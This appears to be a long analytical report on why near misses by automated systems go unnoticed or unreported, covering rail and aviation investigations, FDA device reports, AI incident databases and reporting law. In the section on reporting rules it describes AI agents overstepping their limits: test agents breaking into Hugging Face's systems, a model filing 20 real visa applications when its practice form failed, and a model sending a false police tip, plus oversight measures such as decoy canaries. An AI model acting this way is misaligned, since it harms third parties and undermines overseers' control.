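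RAIB is certain that the design was flawed. European standards required the control of train speeds to meet the highest of four safety levels, which allows about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. GEST met only the second level, and its designers relied on the signallers' visual check to make up the difference. That check could add safety only if the information on the screen came by a route that didn't share GEST's faults. The engineers in France who wrote the specifications didn't include this requirement, and their colleagues in Spain who wrote the program probably did not know that the two routes had to be separate.

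The supplier was also developing GEST for a French high-speed line, where it changed the radio block centre's memory so that restrictions survived a restart. This happened to remove the danger. The supplier could have made the same change in Wales, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

After the failure, staff at Machynlleth had to re-enter the restrictions by hand after every restart and send out a test train before normal service resumed. A later procedure replaced these steps with a second reset and an independent check of the data log. Maintenance staff now also confirm every day that trains are receiving the restrictions. A software update in March 2019 removed the cause of the type of restart that had exposed the fault.

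RAIB also recommended a procedure for saving data after future failures. The rail regulator, ORR, listed this recommendation as "Implemented" in a 2021 letter, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*. The recommendation for a permanent technical fix stayed open longer. A later ORR letter with the same title (Stewart, 2024) listed it as "Closed" more than six years after the failure.

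### Qantas flight 72 and its precursor

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight upset* (2011), also describes a much less eventful flight of the same aircraft 25 months earlier, on which the same air data inertial reference unit had failed in the same way.

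The unit was one of three on the aircraft that measure airspeed, altitude, angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) and other flight data. The faulty unit intermittently gave the value of one measurement the label of another, as if someone had written a correct altitude in the space for airspeed. It didn't mark these false values, or "spikes", as invalid, so other systems treated them as real.

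According to ATSB, the flight control computers guarded against false angle-of-attack values by comparing the values from all three units. If one of the two values they normally used was far from the others, they relied on a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well against a single spike, but could fail if there were several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. On flight 72, the computers reacted to such spikes by pushing the nose down about two minutes after the unit began to fail, and again less than three minutes later. The captain responded promptly both times, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

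The earlier flight, from Hong Kong to Perth, was on 12 September 2006. Before dawn, the crew began to receive false stall and overspeed warnings and a stream of caution messages that changed too quickly to read or act on. They consulted the airline's engineers by radio but could not solve the problem. About half an hour after the failure began, they noticed a weak, flickering fault light on the overhead panel and switched off the part of the unit that supplies air data. The messages stopped and the flight continued normally. The fault never affected the flight controls.

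The crew wrote in the aircraft's technical log that the unit had failed and that they had received numerous messages. Maintenance staff realigned and tested the unit according to the manufacturer's instructions, found no fault and returned the aircraft to service. The records therefore showed an equipment fault that had cleared. The crew had identified the right unit, but nobody recognised that the event could have been dangerous.

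It is unclear whether the 2006 flight was a near miss, because investigators had no flight data from it and couldn't check whether the angle-of-attack data had spiked. The stall warnings suggest that it had. The same failure occurred on another Qantas A330 on 27 December 2008, and the recorders showed neither spikes nor stall warnings. If the 2006 warnings did come from spikes, only the chance timing of those spikes kept the nose from dropping during the half hour before the crew switched off the data.

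The ATSB nevertheless concluded that there were "good reasons" for not investigating further in 2006. The airline's A330 maintenance records from 2003 to 2008 contained 119 events in which one of these units reported a fault, or about 20 a year. Only three involved data spikes. Engineers removed the unit after 24 of the other 116 events, and the manufacturer confirmed a lasting fault in only 12. At least 22 of the 119 appear to have been a harmless failure known as "dozing", in which the unit stopped sending data. An airline that investigated every such fault would have opened about 40 cases for each one that involved data spikes.

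ATSB's own evidence, however, suggests that someone comparing fault messages could have told the 2006 event apart from routine faults. The aircraft's maintenance system lists these messages after each flight. The lists from all three data-spike flights were very similar, with false warnings about heated sensors and satellite navigation as well as the unit's own fault, and none of the other 116 events produced the same pattern. But an unusual list doesn't show that an aircraft might dive. In 2006 nobody knew of the weakness in the flight control computers, so even an engineer who noticed the pattern would have had little reason to think it dangerous.

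Once investigators knew the pattern, Airbus searched a database of these lists for an unusual combination of messages, because searching for all faults in the unit's inertial data would have produced too many results to handle. The database covered 248 of the 397 A330 and A340 aircraft with this model of unit. The search found the three known events and one other, which closer study showed to be unrelated.

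The unit's own memory was much less useful. It should have stored several fault messages during flight 72 but stored none, because the failure had also disrupted the way it saved data. Investigators could still see the spikes in the flight recorder data. They never established what triggered the failure. They judged most of the possible triggers unlikely, but couldn't determine whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

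Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off a unit that behaved this way. During the December 2008 failure, the crew followed it within 28 seconds. Airbus then redesigned the way the flight control computers process the angle of attack, and the manufacturer improved the unit's self-test. Qantas and its subsidiary Jetstar began recording more data from the unit on their A330s.

The ATSB also found a gap in airlines' record-keeping. A manufacturer normally hears of a fault only if the airline removes the unit and sends it back, and the airline's own database may not identify which unit was involved. A unit that fails once, moves to another aircraft and fails again a year later can therefore look like two unrelated problems. The ATSB recommended fuller records but did not think they would have prevented the accident, since this unit had not failed often enough to stand out.

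### Lion Air flight 043

On 28 October 2018, the automatic trim on Lion Air flight 043, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, repeatedly adjusted the tail to push the nose down. The crew recovered and completed the flight. The next day, the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as flight 610 and crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes later. All 189 people on board died, as Euronews (2019) reported when Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, released its findings.

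KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) links the two flights through a faulty angle-of-attack sensor that maintenance staff had installed before flight 043. That sensor was the only source of data for MCAS, an automatic system that pushes the nose down when the angle of attack appears too high. A single faulty sensor could therefore trigger it, whereas on the A330 it took a rare pattern of spikes to defeat a comparison between three sources.

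The crew of flight 043 could hardly have missed the problem. They could describe what the aircraft did but could not identify the system responsible, because nobody had told pilots that MCAS existed. After landing, their entry in the aircraft's log left out key symptoms, and maintenance staff did not correct the fault. The chain therefore broke partly at tracing the cause and partly at filing the report.

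A poor log entry can do more harm than failing to file a report with a safety office, because engineers use the log to decide what to test and the next crew reads it to learn what went wrong on the last flight. A near-miss report that takes a month to reach an analyst would have come too late here, since the aircraft flew again the next day.

A complete entry might still not have saved flight 610. The Qantas crew named the right unit in 2006, but the engineers who tested it found nothing. That unit worked normally after it was reset, whereas a faulty sensor stays faulty, so the right test would have been more likely to find the fault in flight 610's sensor. An entry that described the nose repeatedly dropping would also have given the airline a reason to ask whether the aircraft should fly.

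According to Euronews, the KNKT attributed the Lion Air 610 crash to design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, and found that the pilots had never learned how to respond quickly when the automatic system malfunctioned. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* quotes Boeing as saying that it was addressing the committee's recommendations and acting to prevent the same flight control conditions from happening again.

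### How a near miss comes to be investigated

The public would probably never have heard of flight 043 if flight 610 had not crashed, and the Qantas event of 2006 would have remained a log entry if nobody had been hurt in 2008. In both cases, investigators started from an accident and worked backwards to a near miss with the same cause. They had no reason to look for similar near misses that were not followed by an accident, although the ATSB did go through years of maintenance records to see how unusual the event was.

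This selection makes near misses look more likely to precede accidents than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automated systems cause 1,000 near misses, and that 10 of them precede an accident with the same cause. Investigators find all 10 by working backwards from the accidents, and they also investigate about 10 of the other 990. About half of the near misses in their reports then preceded an accident, compared with 1% of all near misses. A reader who relied only on the reports would overestimate the chance of an accident about fiftyfold.

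The Cambrian case is a partial exception, because RAIB investigated it even though no accident followed. But the case stood out, since a train had passed through a safety restriction at well over twice the permitted speed, and the line was a pilot installation for signalling that might spread across Britain's main railway network. Even so, Rail Technology Magazine's *RAIB to investigate Cambrian line ERTMS failure* (2018) reported the launch of the investigation only on 22 February 2018, four months after the event. If the fourth driver had said nothing, a later driver might have spoken up, or a signaller might have found the fault when trying to change a restriction. The fault might also have disappeared after a reset, and nobody would have learned that trains had been running too fast.

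Investigators can't tell from the surviving records how often GEST failed. RAIB found that the Operation thread could stop without any immediate effect on trains, because the radio block centre kept the correct restrictions until its next restart. There was no limit on how long this could last. An earlier stoppage could therefore have begun and ended unnoticed.

For the Qantas failure, the ATSB gave rates of three known data-spike events in more than 128 million hours of unit operation and one resulting dive in more than 28 million flight hours. The dive rate is probably reliable, because a dive that injures passengers is hard to overlook. The data-spike rate is less certain, and the count of three is best read as a minimum. Airbus had no fault lists from more than a third of the relevant aircraft, and crews elsewhere may have switched off a malfunctioning unit without reporting it.

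A detailed case can nevertheless justify a repair without any estimate of frequency. Investigators needed only one failure to prove that the signallers' check depended on the program it was supposed to check, and only one dive to prove that spikes 1.2 seconds apart could get past the A330's defences. Counting log entries would not have revealed either flaw. RAIB and ATSB could also establish these flaws without knowing for certain what had triggered the failures, because the designs were unsafe whatever the trigger.

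These cases can't show whether automated near misses go unreported more often than human ones. Investigators chose them for their consequences or their importance to future systems, and did not match them with similar human errors. They also come from industries with independent investigators and, on the trains and the A330s, recorders that nobody on board had to switch on. A near miss in a hospital's ordering software may have neither, and it may be no one's job to look for it.

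## What incident databases and reporting rules record

Incident databases hold reports of thousands of events, including some in hospitals, whereas investigators can study only a handful in depth. But an event reaches a database only if a rule requires someone to report it or someone chooses to, so the contents depend as much on the reporting rules and the report form as on what the automated systems did.

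### Reports on AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Its rule on malfunctions covers near misses better than most because manufacturers must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. If a pump delivers ten times the set dose and a nurse stops it at once, whether the manufacturer must report it depends on the harm that the same fault would be likely to cause if it happened again.

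In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 FDA-cleared AI devices. Of these reports, 857 (91%) were malfunctions, 84 were injuries and two were deaths. In principle, the FDA's MAUDE database could therefore hold hundreds of automated near misses.

Two of the reports concern the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff view patients' heart monitors remotely. In both, the system failed to send emergency alerts to the people who should have received them, though no patient was seriously harmed. These look like automated near misses, but nobody can tell from two reports how often the alerts failed. MAUDE doesn't record how often a device is used, so its data can't provide a failure rate.

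The number of reports about a product is a poor measure of its safety. A system that identifies microbes in patients' samples and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app account for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers of these two products may be more diligent about reporting. They also state that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the AI reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure seems inconsistent with their breakdown by product type, in which the four largest types account for 776 reports, or 82%. The reports are heavily concentrated by either figure, but the difference from devices without AI is less certain.

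Many reports also lack basic facts. Of the 943, none gave the location of the event, 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional (compared with 43% for medical devices in general), and 32% omitted the date of the event (compared with 22%). A missing date matters more for software than for a hip implant, because the program may have changed since the event and an engineer may not know which version to test. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of the FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates.

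The labels on reports can also be misleading. In both reports filed as deaths, the family or the manufacturer said that the glucose meter had nothing to do with the death. In another report, a heart analysis gave a patient the all-clear in January 2019, but the patient later had serious chest pain and a scan showed that the analysis was wrong. The manufacturer filed the event as an injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. Users caused some of the glucose meter's reported "malfunctions", including one user who had used expired test strips.

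MAUDE therefore can't reliably separate automated near misses from human ones. In a 2024 review of 429 reports on AI devices, Handley and colleagues judged that AI might have played a part in 108, and found too little information to decide in another 148. The standard problem codes don't help much. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which followed 903 devices, sorted reports into 27 broad categories of device problem, one of which covers all software, AI or not.

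The free text of each report gives a better idea of what happened. *More than algorithms* (2023), on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, summarises a study in which two researchers read the free text of 266 reports from 2015 to 2021, classified each report separately and then settled their differences. They found harm in 16% of the reports and near misses in 4% (11 events), including some in which a user noticed that a device had calculated an overdose of insulin or radiation. They classified 66% as hazards, meaning problems that could cause harm in different circumstances. However, the PSNet summary describes most of the 266 events as near misses.

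The two descriptions differ so much because the researchers counted an event as a near miss only if someone had stepped in to prevent harm. They classed it as a hazard if the patient escaped harm by luck. Some of the 175 hazards would be near misses under a definition that includes recovery by chance, but probably not all, because the hazards also included faults that hadn't yet endangered anyone. To count near misses in MAUDE, an analyst has to reread the reports with a fixed definition, and the share could be anywhere from a few per cent to a large majority.

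The same study found mistakes in using a device in only 7% of reports, but 56% of those reports involved harm, compared with 13% of reports about problems with the device. This difference is weak evidence that user mistakes are more dangerous than device problems, because manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, and a manufacturer is unlikely to hear about a user's mistake unless somebody was hurt. Near misses that users caused and corrected would mostly be missing, which would raise the share of reported user mistakes that involved harm.

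Later studies have covered more devices, but these problems remain. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 489 reports, 458 of them about malfunctions, for only 36 devices (5.2% of its sample). The other 95% may have worked well, or nobody may have reported their failures. *From model failure to system harm* concludes that such reports show AI systems can be involved in harm, but can't be used to estimate reliably how often.

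Comparing reports over time is difficult for the same reason. According to the Reuters special report *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury for a surgical navigation system in the roughly three years before its maker added AI. If more reports arrived afterwards, the cause might be the AI, a larger number of operations, or surgeons becoming more likely to suspect the device. To tell which, an investigator would need the number of operations in each period and enough detail to see what the software did in each case.

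Some failures of AI devices don't fit the idea of a malfunction. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a certain disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been right, because 20% of patients given that estimate should be healthy. But if the device gives the same estimate to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are far too high. A report about a single patient would not reveal this, and a doctor who spots one doubtful estimate and orders another test has no clear reason to file a report. Doctors are also unlikely to report a program they have found useless and learned to ignore.

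Other countries offer no better source. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 20 regulators' device databases as of May 2025. Most did not mark which devices use AI, and some regulators, including those in China and India, did not make their adverse-event records public. The researchers had to search for devices by name, and names can differ between countries. They compare the result to driving in severe fog, where you can see enough to avoid a truck but not less obvious objects, and near misses are similarly easy to overlook.

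### Public databases of AI incidents

Several public databases collect AI incidents from every field. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) explains that volunteers submit events and editors select which to publish. The OECD's monitor instead searches the web for media reports and classifies them automatically.

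Both methods depend largely on someone having already made the event public, and journalists need a source and a story. A patient who took the wrong dose may complain, sue or talk to a reporter. If a pharmacist refused to dispense the dose, the patient probably never learned of it, and the pharmacist has little reason to contact a reporter about an event that would make a weak story. Near misses therefore enter these databases mainly when they are spectacular, or when a company or researcher chooses to publish them. They are scarce in public databases because of how the databases collect events, so their scarcity is not evidence that automated systems seldom come close to causing harm.

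Wei and Heim add that these databases lack industry support and often lack the information needed to learn from an event. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and such contributors seldom have access to a company's logs. Even a perfect summary of news coverage would leave out which control failed and what stopped the harm.

Fuller coverage is possible where several groups report the same kind of event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One central system supplies most of the reports, and at least ten others contribute. Staff of the air traffic organisation supplied 7% of all the reports and added detail to another 7% that others had already filed. But bird strikes are easier to record than most events, because they often leave a dent or a carcass and nobody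 disputes whether a bird was involved. Extra reporting systems would add little if all their users were looking at the same display and it showed nothing wrong.

### What the rules ask for

Laws can require reports of events that no journalist hears about, but each law covers only the events that meet its reporting criteria. Of the seven sets of rules in the table, only three clearly cover near misses, and one of those is voluntary.

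| Rule | What triggers a report | Do near misses count? | Who reports | Is the automation's role recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident", such as serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental-rights law | No | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Yes, because the AI must have led to the harm |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", in most cases one with death, injury or very large losses | Only if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls | Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models | Yes |
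| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | An incident tied to "critical harm" from a frontier model | Not as a general class | Developers of frontier models | Yes |
| US road-safety regulator's crash-reporting order | A crash of a certain severity with the automation in use shortly before impact | No | Vehicle manufacturers and operators | Whether it was in use, but not whether it was the cause |
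| FDA malfunction rule | A malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurred | Yes, in effect | Manufacturers | Not separately from other software |
| EU aviation occurrence reporting | A listed occurrence, such as a near collision | Yes | Pilots, controllers, engineers and their employers | Mainly when a technical failure is the occurrence |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, 16 October 2026 | An AI agent's uninstructed breach of its limits, or a foreseeable or imminent risk of one | Yes | Nobody has to | Yes, as the main subject |

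Article 73 of the AI Act will have little effect for some time, because an amending law of July 2026, known as the Omnibus, postponed the Act's duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028.

A threshold based on harm excludes near misses by definition. It also excludes many actual breaches. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Californian officials said that this did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A similar attack stopped by a firewall at the last moment would not meet the threshold either.

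The wording of the law helps explain the officials' view. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that SB 53 uses thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if harm such as death or injury follows. The only trigger that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. An agent can break into another company's computers without deceiving its own developer in this way.

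Developers often can't see the harm that would trigger the duty to report. If a company discovers that somebody has copied a model's weights, any injury that follows will happen elsewhere, perhaps months later, and nobody may connect it with the theft. A rule that requires reports only after harm occurs lets the company keep the theft to itself during the weeks when a warning would be most useful.

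Legislators have a reason to base reporting rules on harm, because others can check it, for example against a death certificate or an invoice. To call something a near miss, somebody has to judge what would have happened if a barrier had failed, and a company can always argue that another barrier would have held. Vague wording makes the rules hard to apply even when harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have no measurable test for "serious harm to a person's health" and would have to map every relevant legal obligation before they could tell whether an AI system had infringed fundamental rights.

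But a rule can avoid both the harm threshold and the guesswork by requiring reports of a specific, observable event. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report any case of smallpox, even if no one else has caught it. An equivalent rule for AI would require companies to report whenever an agent reaches a system outside its permitted area. A company could check its logs to see whether that had happened, without having to estimate how bad it might have been.

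The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA comes close to this because its definition of a control incident includes breaches that affect nobody outside the company. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that appears to qualify, but that a rule based on deaths or losses would not cover. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them and said that nothing had compromised its systems.

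The guidance is less definite about near misses, because whether a risk is "reasonably foreseeable" is again a matter of judgement. According to the National Law Review, the agencies want organisations to preserve the actions and tool calls that their controls rejected, as well as those that went through. They also suggest "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it shouldn't. After meeting any legal duties, organisations can voluntarily share what they know about near misses with NIST and the NSA.

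Rules that cover near misses can still fail to catch them. Gomez and colleagues built a scheme of eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention, and the last criterion covers near misses. When they applied it to ten cases, the scheme escalated five, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. One alert was for a platform for AI agents that had left a database exposed. This had caused little harm so far but had the potential for much more, and the near-miss criterion picked it up as intended. But the scheme discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, a case the researchers themselves had labelled a near miss.

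The first step in their scheme is to decide whether AI was a cause. The near-miss criterion then applies only if the failure could affect other systems or countries, so an event can be excluded at either step. The exercise is better evidence of how these criteria interact than of how many near misses they would find. It can't show how often the scheme would work in practice, because the designers chose the ten cases themselves and there is no independent list of correct answers.

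A reporting deadline helps only after somebody discovers the event. According to Hoefer, Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring a report within, say, three days of discovery would have shortened only the time between detection and notification, which was the shortest part of the delay. Rules need to require looking for events as well as reporting them, but most of the rules in the table require only reporting.

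### Arguments over a wider duty

GovAI's brief recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to events during a model's training, testing and internal use. It notes that although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public learned of the recent AI breaches from researchers, government evaluators, the affected companies and the developers themselves. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons with each other.

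Hoefer argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows only what failed once. A regulator that receives reports from several companies might notice that the same kind of control keeps failing, which no company could see from its own records. Few governments are ready to do this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

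The most obvious objection to reporting every blocked action is volume. At a hypothetical company whose agents attempt 10 million actions a day, controls that block one in 10,000 would block 365,000 a year. If one in 1,000 of these would otherwise have led to harm, the 365 important reports would be hard to find among more than 364,000 unimportant ones. Qantas's maintenance records posed the same problem on a smaller scale, with a few data spikes among many routine faults.

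A company would not need to file a separate report for each event. If the 365,000 blocked actions had 40 underlying causes, it could file 40 reports and give the number of events for each. Gomez and colleagues suggest another method for continuous harms, based on how banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some fraud every day and raises an alarm when losses exceed a set limit. A developer could likewise report when the rate of blocked actions doubles after an update. This would work only if companies counted the same things in the same way, and a company whose controls had been weak from the start would see no sudden change to report.

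Grouping can also hide a rare and dangerous event among many harmless ones that look similar. The FDA's test of recurrence could help. Each group would get its own report if one more event of the same kind could plausibly cause death, serious injury or a breach of another organisation's systems. Companies would still have to use their judgement, but 40 times instead of 365,000.

Cost is a better objection than volume, because someone has to investigate before a report is worth reading. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. They want the state to build infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, along with strong standards on conflicts of interest. They also point out that the developer of an open model, which anyone can download, can't see what happens when other people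 run it. Reporting would have to extend to the businesses that deploy such models, many of which will have no safety staff.

Reporting also creates work for the authorities. Babic and colleagues considered large-scale analysis of the text of MAUDE reports unfeasible at present. Ong and colleagues tried automated text analysis on reports from several countries and found it too inaccurate, although newer language models may do better. If lawmakers widened the duty to report without paying for people to check and follow up reports, the result might resemble MAUDE, which has broad reporting requirements but contains hundreds of reports without a location. One simple improvement would be for automated systems to fill in their own version number, the time and the action they attempted, so that staff would only have to describe what they saw and did.

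Companies report defensively in two ways. Some file everything that might count, to protect themselves from a charge of concealment. The manufacturer that filed its analyst's mistake as a device injury may have been doing this, or may simply have been careful. Others file as little as the law allows and have a lawyer check every sentence. Hoefer explains that they do this because a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove. The National Law Review article already advises companies to investigate incidents under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal protections.

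According to Wei and Heim, who compared nine safety-critical industries in the United States, a single reporting system rarely works for both learning and punishment. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants, dispatchers and technicians. In 2024 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining mandatory reporting of AI incidents with voluntary reporting and a channel for the public, and having an independent agency investigate significant incidents.

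GovAI instead suggests a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to a company that reports early and candidly. A company could use an early report to escape responsibility for recklessness. Lawmakers could limit this risk by protecting only the report, so that regulators and courts could still use the underlying logs, and by denying protection to any company that had ignored an earlier warning of the same fault. These terms suit near misses better than accidents, because a near miss leaves no injured person whose claim the protection might block.

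Reports would be harder to keep confidential when one organisation's near miss is another's breach. If an agent gets into a supplier's network and an alarm stops it before it reaches any data, the developer may regard this as a near miss and want to report it in confidence. But the supplier has had an intruder in its network and needs to know at once. The October guidance recommends telling organisations whose systems an agent has compromised, including those that were not its final target, and giving them timelines and transcripts. A confidential system for near misses would need an exception for such cases, and companies would then know that some of what they reported could reach an organisation that might bring a claim against them.

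## Experiments and surveys on noticing and reporting

When an event is missing from a database, researchers can't tell whether staff overlooked it, thought it unimportant or preferred to keep quiet. They can separate these explanations by staging events in experiments or by asking people in surveys about events they never reported.

### Noticing: watching a machine that is usually right

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that automation complacency, or checking a trusted system less, affects performance. Their two experiments used 40 people and a flight simulation on a personal computer. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes what appears to be the first of these experiments in more detail.

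In that experiment, 24 adults used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while an automatic routine monitored four meters for them. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer drifted off centre. If the routine detected the drift, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had to spot the drift and press a key. After ten seconds the fault corrected itself, whether or not the participant had noticed it. A fault the participant missed was therefore much like an unnoticed near miss, since it ended harmlessly and the participant never learned of it.

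For some participants, the routine caught the same number of drifts in every ten-minute block, either 14 of the 16 or nine. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels. Participants whose routine varied soon caught more than 80% of the drifts that it missed, while those whose routine was constant went on missing many more. The difference between the two groups wasn't significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every later block. Near the end, the researchers switched the routine off for 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer drifts than the other group.

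Constant reliability apparently had the same effect whether it was high or low. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, and the evidence is weak because the groups were very small. If the result holds, people stop checking because the machine behaves predictably, and this can happen even with a mediocre system.

The instructions could have exaggerated complacency in both groups. The researchers warned everyone that the routine was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed, but also told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel, so someone who neglected the meters was partly doing as asked. This can't explain the difference between the groups, though, because both had the same instructions.

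Complacency is hard to see in a system's overall results. If the automation catches a share *r* of faults and the person catches a share *h* of the rest, together they catch

*r* + (1 − *r*)*h*.

With *r* at 87.5%, an attentive person who catches 80% of the remainder brings the total to 97.5%, and a complacent one who catches 40% (an invented figure) brings it to 92.5%. A manager might think that five-point difference unimportant, but it grows to 40 points if the automation stops, because *r* falls to zero and the totals become 80% and 40%, at least until the complacent person starts paying attention again.

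Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the meters was their only task, however reliable the routine was. This suggests that competing work is a large part of the problem, and that a nurse with six patients is more likely to miss a pump's error than a technician who only watches pumps. However, each session lasted only 30 minutes, which is about as long as people could keep up effective visual attention in the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited, so the technician might do much worse over a whole night.

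In another experiment in the 1992 report, the researchers asked people to note a machine's odd behaviour and mention it afterwards. They automated one of the three tasks for each of three groups of six people and built in occasional oddities, such as a slow drift of the target or a pump that switched off late. Participants reported 50% of the oddities in the joystick task, 40% in the meter task and 25% in the fuel task. These figures are only a rough guide to how closely people supervised the machine, because the oddities did no damage and the researchers deliberately didn't ask about them after every block. But participants didn't report at least half of the oddities, even though the session was short and they had nothing to fear from speaking up.

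Automating one task can also free people to notice problems in another. In the same experiment, participants were better at spotting drifting meters while software handled the joystick task, although the gain faded with practice.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. This bias leads to errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which someone follows the system's wrong advice. According to the review, neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. Adding a second reviewer may therefore not help if both people see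 the same recommendation.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, are more hopeful about training. They give an example of complacency in someone who knew the product well. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested its Autopilot driver-assistance system and wrote in an email praising it that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. The missed exits harmed nobody. Weeks later, a driver who had been watching a film died when Autopilot failed to tell a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

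Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards, so that users understand what a system can and can't do. This doesn't necessarily contradict the review, because training is more likely to fix misunderstanding than wandering attention. A course could correct a driver's false belief that the car can detect every obstacle, but the simulator participants already knew that their routine was imperfect and still missed its failures. Users may also need training for each new product, because at least one study that Kahn and colleagues cite found that drivers who had started with a more capable system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable.

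Encouraging people to distrust machines doesn't solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite the US Army's Patriot missile system as an example of people following a machine's incorrect directions, but they also describe a case involving the Navy's AEGIS combat system in which a bias against the automation caused harm.

The simulator results can't be used as detection rates for a hospital or a signalling centre. The routine failed at least twice every ten minutes, whereas a good infusion pump might run for months between failures. Rarer failures would probably make people check even less. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would remain a problem with automation that was 99% reliable or better, but they didn't test this. In other ways, failures were harder to catch in the laboratory than at work. A participant had ten seconds and no colleagues, while several people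 may see a wrong prescription over several hours.

The evidence was also always on the screen, because the pointer visibly moved. But on the Cambrian line, comparing the signallers' screen more closely with the printed list would have revealed nothing. Complacency explains why people miss a failure they could have seen, but not why they miss one that the display hides. An investigator who confuses the two will recommend more vigilance when people need a separate source of information.

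### Recognising: a lucky escape or a job well done

Someone who notices an event still has to see that it could have ended badly. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version. Participants rated the manager who had narrowly escaped failure much like the one who had succeeded, and rated both significantly differently from the one who had failed. Experience of space projects apparently did not prevent this. An organisation that judges managers in the same way has no reason to ask how close a mission came to failing.

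Other studies tested whether hearing about near misses changes what people do next. In one, by Dillon and Tinsley, participants planned a vehicle's daily operations in a computer game and could look up estimates of wheel damage. Two groups received the same introduction and failure data, but one also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option.

That could be sensible. Suppose that a manager thinks a vehicle's chance of failing on each trip is either 10% or 50%, with both equally likely, so that the average is 30%. After one trip without a failure, the 10% figure becomes more likely, and the average falls to

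(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 24%.

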